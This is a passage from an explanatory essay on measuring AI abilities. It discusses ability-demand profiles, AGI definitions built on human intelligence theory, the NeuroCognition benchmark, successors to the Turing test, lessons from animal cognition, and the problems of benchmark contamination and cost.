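| reasoning 1, knowledge 3 | 1.00 × 0.12 = 12% | 0.88 × 0.88 = 78% |

Models A and B each score about 45% on a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of question. But based on their profiles, A has a 44% chance of correctly answering a new question with a demand of 3 for reasoning and 2 for knowledge, while B has only a 12% chance. Someone who knew only the benchmark scores would expect them to do equally well on it.

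Zhou and colleagues make their real predictions with a more flexible statistical method, trained on each model's past results. They score it by the probability that a question the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The table shows averages over 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. It also includes two rival methods that predict success from the text of the question.

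| Questions to predict | Ratings of demands | Fine-tuned language model | Simple word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings have their greatest advantage on unfamiliar material, where predictions are most useful, but they also become less reliable there, especially for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because they had few questions hard enough to challenge such models. The problem will be worse for the much stronger models released since, unless someone adds harder questions.

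Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2026, says that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The preprint gives 0.88 for GPT-4o, but this is the ranking measure described above, on familiar tasks, not the share of predictions that were correct.

The ratings also help in judging benchmarks. A set of civil-service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning turned out to also require a good deal of nearly every other ability. Several benchmarks for reasoning about time contained questions of similar difficulty, so they could hardly distinguish a good model from a very good one.

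Zhou and colleagues say that their profiles explain success and failure causally, and they are partly right. If a model's reasoning ability is 2 and a question requires 4, we can explain the failure by the shortfall and predict that the model would have done better on an easier question. This is like saying that someone couldn't lift a suitcase because it was too heavy for him. Neither explanation describes the underlying mechanism, such as how his muscles work. Anna and Ben, who multiply by different methods, could have identical profiles, and so could two networks that add by different circuits.

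A profile therefore describes a model's behaviour better, but it doesn't identify the mechanism behind it. The ratings also describe what a question seems to demand, and a model may use a shortcut that avoids that demand. Zhou and colleagues try to account for this by rating how unusual each question is and how easily one could guess the answer. This helps with memorised and multiple-choice questions, but these ratings can't account for a cue that nobody has noticed, such as the word overlap that BERT relied on.

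### Human abilities as a template

Zhou and colleagues chose their scales partly because they are useful for describing machines. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, instead takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed from more than a century of research into which test results correlate in people. The paper defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

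The scheme has ten components, each worth up to 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the total is out of date, but its profile is still interesting because a person who was excellent at mathematics and could not form any new memories would have a neurological disorder.

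Adding the ten scores together hides such gaps. A system could score 90% overall with a zero for long-term memory, and it would be unable to learn its colleagues' names or its employer's habits. In many jobs this would matter more than its other nine abilities. The ten separate scores are much more informative than the total, and they support a modest claim about which human-like tasks the system can do.

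It is less clear that the ten categories suit machines. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without referring to the literature on human intelligence tests, so Hendrycks and colleagues improve on that by using this literature. But the categories come from differences between people. Psychologists treat two tests as measures of one ability because people who do well on one usually do well on the other, and scores on the same tests may not be correlated across language models. Zhou and colleagues doubt that "working memory" and "processing speed" tell us much about AI. One reason for doubt is that a model's speed depends on the computer it runs on, and what it can remember depends heavily on its harness.

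Haznitrama and colleagues put the question to a more direct test with a benchmark called NeuroCognition. They adapted three tests that psychologists and clinicians use with people. One was Raven's matrices, which Webb also adapted for GPT-3. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player has to discover an unstated rule for matching cards, such as colour or shape, and notice when it changes. The third test measures spatial working memory. Tokens are hidden in boxes, one at a time, and the player has to find them all without reopening boxes that must be empty. The score for this test is

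share of tokens found × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

A player who finds all eight tokens in 40 guesses, ten of them pointless, scores 1 × 0.75 = 0.75.

A language model has no memory between turns, so the researchers included the full history of moves in each prompt. They accept that the test then no longer measures how well the model holds information in mind, which is half of working memory, but argue that it still measures the other half, using that information. When they gave the same history to 11 people, the average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98, which put almost everyone so near the maximum that the test could hardly measure differences between them. Clinicians' evidence about what the scores mean comes from the version without the history, so it doesn't necessarily apply to the version the models took.

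The ten models and the people had difficulty with different things. People did much better on Raven's matrices as pictures (81%) than as strings of symbols (43%), while models usually did better with text. In the box test, people mainly had trouble remembering, whereas some models did badly even when given the full history. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty using information they already have.

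For some of the models, trouble reading the pictures seems at least as good an explanation as poor working memory. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures of the boxes and 0.99 when it also received a description in words. A model that couldn't keep track of the boxes should have failed with the description too, so GPT-5 probably had trouble reading the pictures. The researchers do separate basic errors, such as choosing a box that doesn't exist, from errors in tracking the game, but a model that misreads a picture may also reopen an empty box, which looks like a tracking error.

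NeuroCognition also gives mixed results by Salaudeen and colleagues' standards. A model's overall score correlated strongly (0.86) with its average on 11 ordinary benchmarks. The correlations with outside tests of the same specific abilities were weaker, at 0.43 for the box test and 0.24 for card sorting. Ideally, tests that isolate particular abilities would show the opposite pattern. With only ten models, these figures are very imprecise, and the true value for the box test could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. The picture version of Raven's matrices had a stronger correlation (0.87) with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract patterns, but that comparison included only six models.

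So human tests can show where a model's difficulties differ from ours. But a low score doesn't mean what it would for a patient, because clinicians interpret scores using facts about people that may not hold for the model.

### Successors to the Turing test

Some proposals keep Turing's idea of judging a machine by what it does but change the task. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed the Total Turing Test around 1990. The candidate is a robot that must be indistinguishable from a person in everything people do with their words and bodies, potentially for a lifetime, though it does not need a brain like ours. For example, it must be able to talk about a cat, recognise one, stroke it and get out of its way.

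He had two reasons for including the body. He thought that words get their meaning partly from our ability to pick out the things they refer to, and that a system which only connects words with other words lacks this ability. He also thought that a robot would escape Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle's man can memorise the rules for manipulating symbols, but he can't do in his head what the robot's cameras and touch sensors do, so he can no longer claim to be the entire system.

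If a robot passed, we would have as much behavioural evidence for its mind as we have for our neighbour's. Maudlin would still want to consider how engineers had built it, but a lifetime of ordinary activity would leave far fewer shortcuts available than five minutes of small talk. As a practical test, it has a stronger form of the drawback French saw in the original, since a robot could fail because of the way it walked. Failure would therefore be weak evidence about intelligence, and no current system is close enough to passing for the result to be informative.

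The philosopher Markus Pantsar objects to the role of deception in Turing's test. He proposes to replace the interrogator with a community, such as mathematicians, whose members work with a system over a longer period. The system passes if they come to treat it as an intelligent participant by the standards they apply to one another. It wouldn't have to imitate human traits such as shyness or making spelling errors. Mathematicians would presumably care whether it had useful ideas, noticed mistakes, and could explain a proof when asked.

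This is closer to how we judge colleagues, and experts who work with a system for months will find many weaknesses that a brief test would miss. A favourable verdict would support the claim that the system can fill an intelligent person's role in that community. It would support a claim about understanding only as far as the community's standards are a reliable guide to understanding. Members may accept a system just because it is fluent, or refuse on principle to accept any machine. Different communities may also disagree, which is a problem if we want to learn about the system itself, but less of one on the response-dependence view of Turing's game.

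Hector Zenil and colleagues go in the other direction and remove human judges altogether. Their test, published in 2025 under the name SuperARC, uses the connection between understanding a sequence and being able to compress it. The system receives a sequence of digits and has to find a short program that produces it and to predict how it continues. The mathematical ideal behind this is Kolmogorov complexity:

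K(x) = length of the shortest program that outputs x

A thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because the instruction "write 01 five hundred times" fully describes them. A thousand digits from coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. A program that lists the alternating digits one by one is correct, but it compresses nothing and gives no reason to expect a particular next digit.

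Examiners can generate as many new sequences as they like, so this test stays useful for longer than a fixed list of questions. A good result would show that a system can find hidden rules in data, which is an important part of science. But no program can calculate K(x) for every sequence, so examiners must estimate it. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, which can make a large difference for short sequences. Zenil and colleagues reported that language models did worse than a method of their own, but they had designed that method on the same principles as the test. A specialised program for compressing digits might score very well but be unable to follow a children's story.

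### Learning from research on animals

Psychologists who study animals can't ask their subjects for explanations, and they have long known that impressive performances can have disappointing causes. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to answer arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions and found that Hans did well only when he could see the questioner and the questioner knew the answer. Hans was reacting to small, unintentional movements that people made when he reached the right number of taps.

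Pfungst's experiment looked only at behaviour, but researchers can learn more when they also know an animal's history. Scrub jays hide food and steal from one another. In 2001, Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton reported that jays later moved their food in private if another bird had watched them hide it. Jays that had never stolen food hardly did this. The difference suggests that experience as a thief plays a part, and that the behaviour isn't just a fixed reaction to being watched. Researchers still disagree about whether the jays think about what the other bird knows.

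With language models, it is possible in principle to control the history and to look inside as well. The Sally-Anne test, a standard test of whether children understand that others can have false beliefs, shows how the evidence could fit together. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands Sally's mistake will say that she'll look in the basket. A language model will have read this story many times, so the right answer is almost worthless as evidence. Researchers could do three other things:

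1. Change a detail that matters. If Sally watches through the window while Anne moves the marble, the answer should change to the box. A model that recites the famous story will still say the basket.
2. Train a model on text without stories about false beliefs, and see whether it can still answer. If it can, it didn't learn the answer as a pattern from such stories.
3. Find the internal activity that seems to represent Sally's belief, and alter it. The model's answer about where Sally will look should change, and its answer about where the marble is should stay the same.

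A shortcut that works on one of these tests may well fail on another, so together they would be much stronger evidence than three more stories. They would support the claim that this model keeps track of beliefs in stories of this kind, but not that it does so in, say, a negotiation, or that it has any experience of other people. They would also meet Konigsberg's demand that researchers add evidence about mechanism to behavioural tests, at least for one narrow ability.

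Work of this kind would also fill a gap. Most benchmarks in Zhou and colleagues' collection don't require any ability to model other minds, and only about 300 of the 16,108 questions could be used to estimate that ability.

### Cost, access and worn-out tests

Retraining a leading model without certain stories would be extremely expensive, so researchers have to use small models and hope the results carry over. Finding all the relevant stories in a large part of the internet would also be difficult. Even ordinary validation takes a lot of expert time. By the time researchers establish what a score means for one model, its developer may have replaced it, as happened to GPT-4.5 between Jones and Bergen's two experiments.

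Outsiders can test commercial models on new versions of the Sally-Anne story, but they need the developer's help for the other two tests. Developers could run the tests themselves, though they have an interest in the result. Open models are easier to study, but the strongest ones are usually less capable than the best commercial models.

A new test also loses value as people use it. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers keep some questions unpublished and put a canary string in the rest. A canary string is an unusual sequence of characters that developers can search for to exclude the test from their training data, so it works only if they cooperate. By Goodhart's law, a test can lose value even if no question leaks, because developers keep the methods that happen to raise scores on it.

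Generating fresh questions by computer helps against leaks, but the generator may produce patterns that a model can learn. Keeping all the questions secret prevents outsiders from checking them for errors, and FrontierMath had many errors. The questions also don't stay secret if the model runs on its developer's computers, because the examiner has to send them to the company and rely on it not to keep them.
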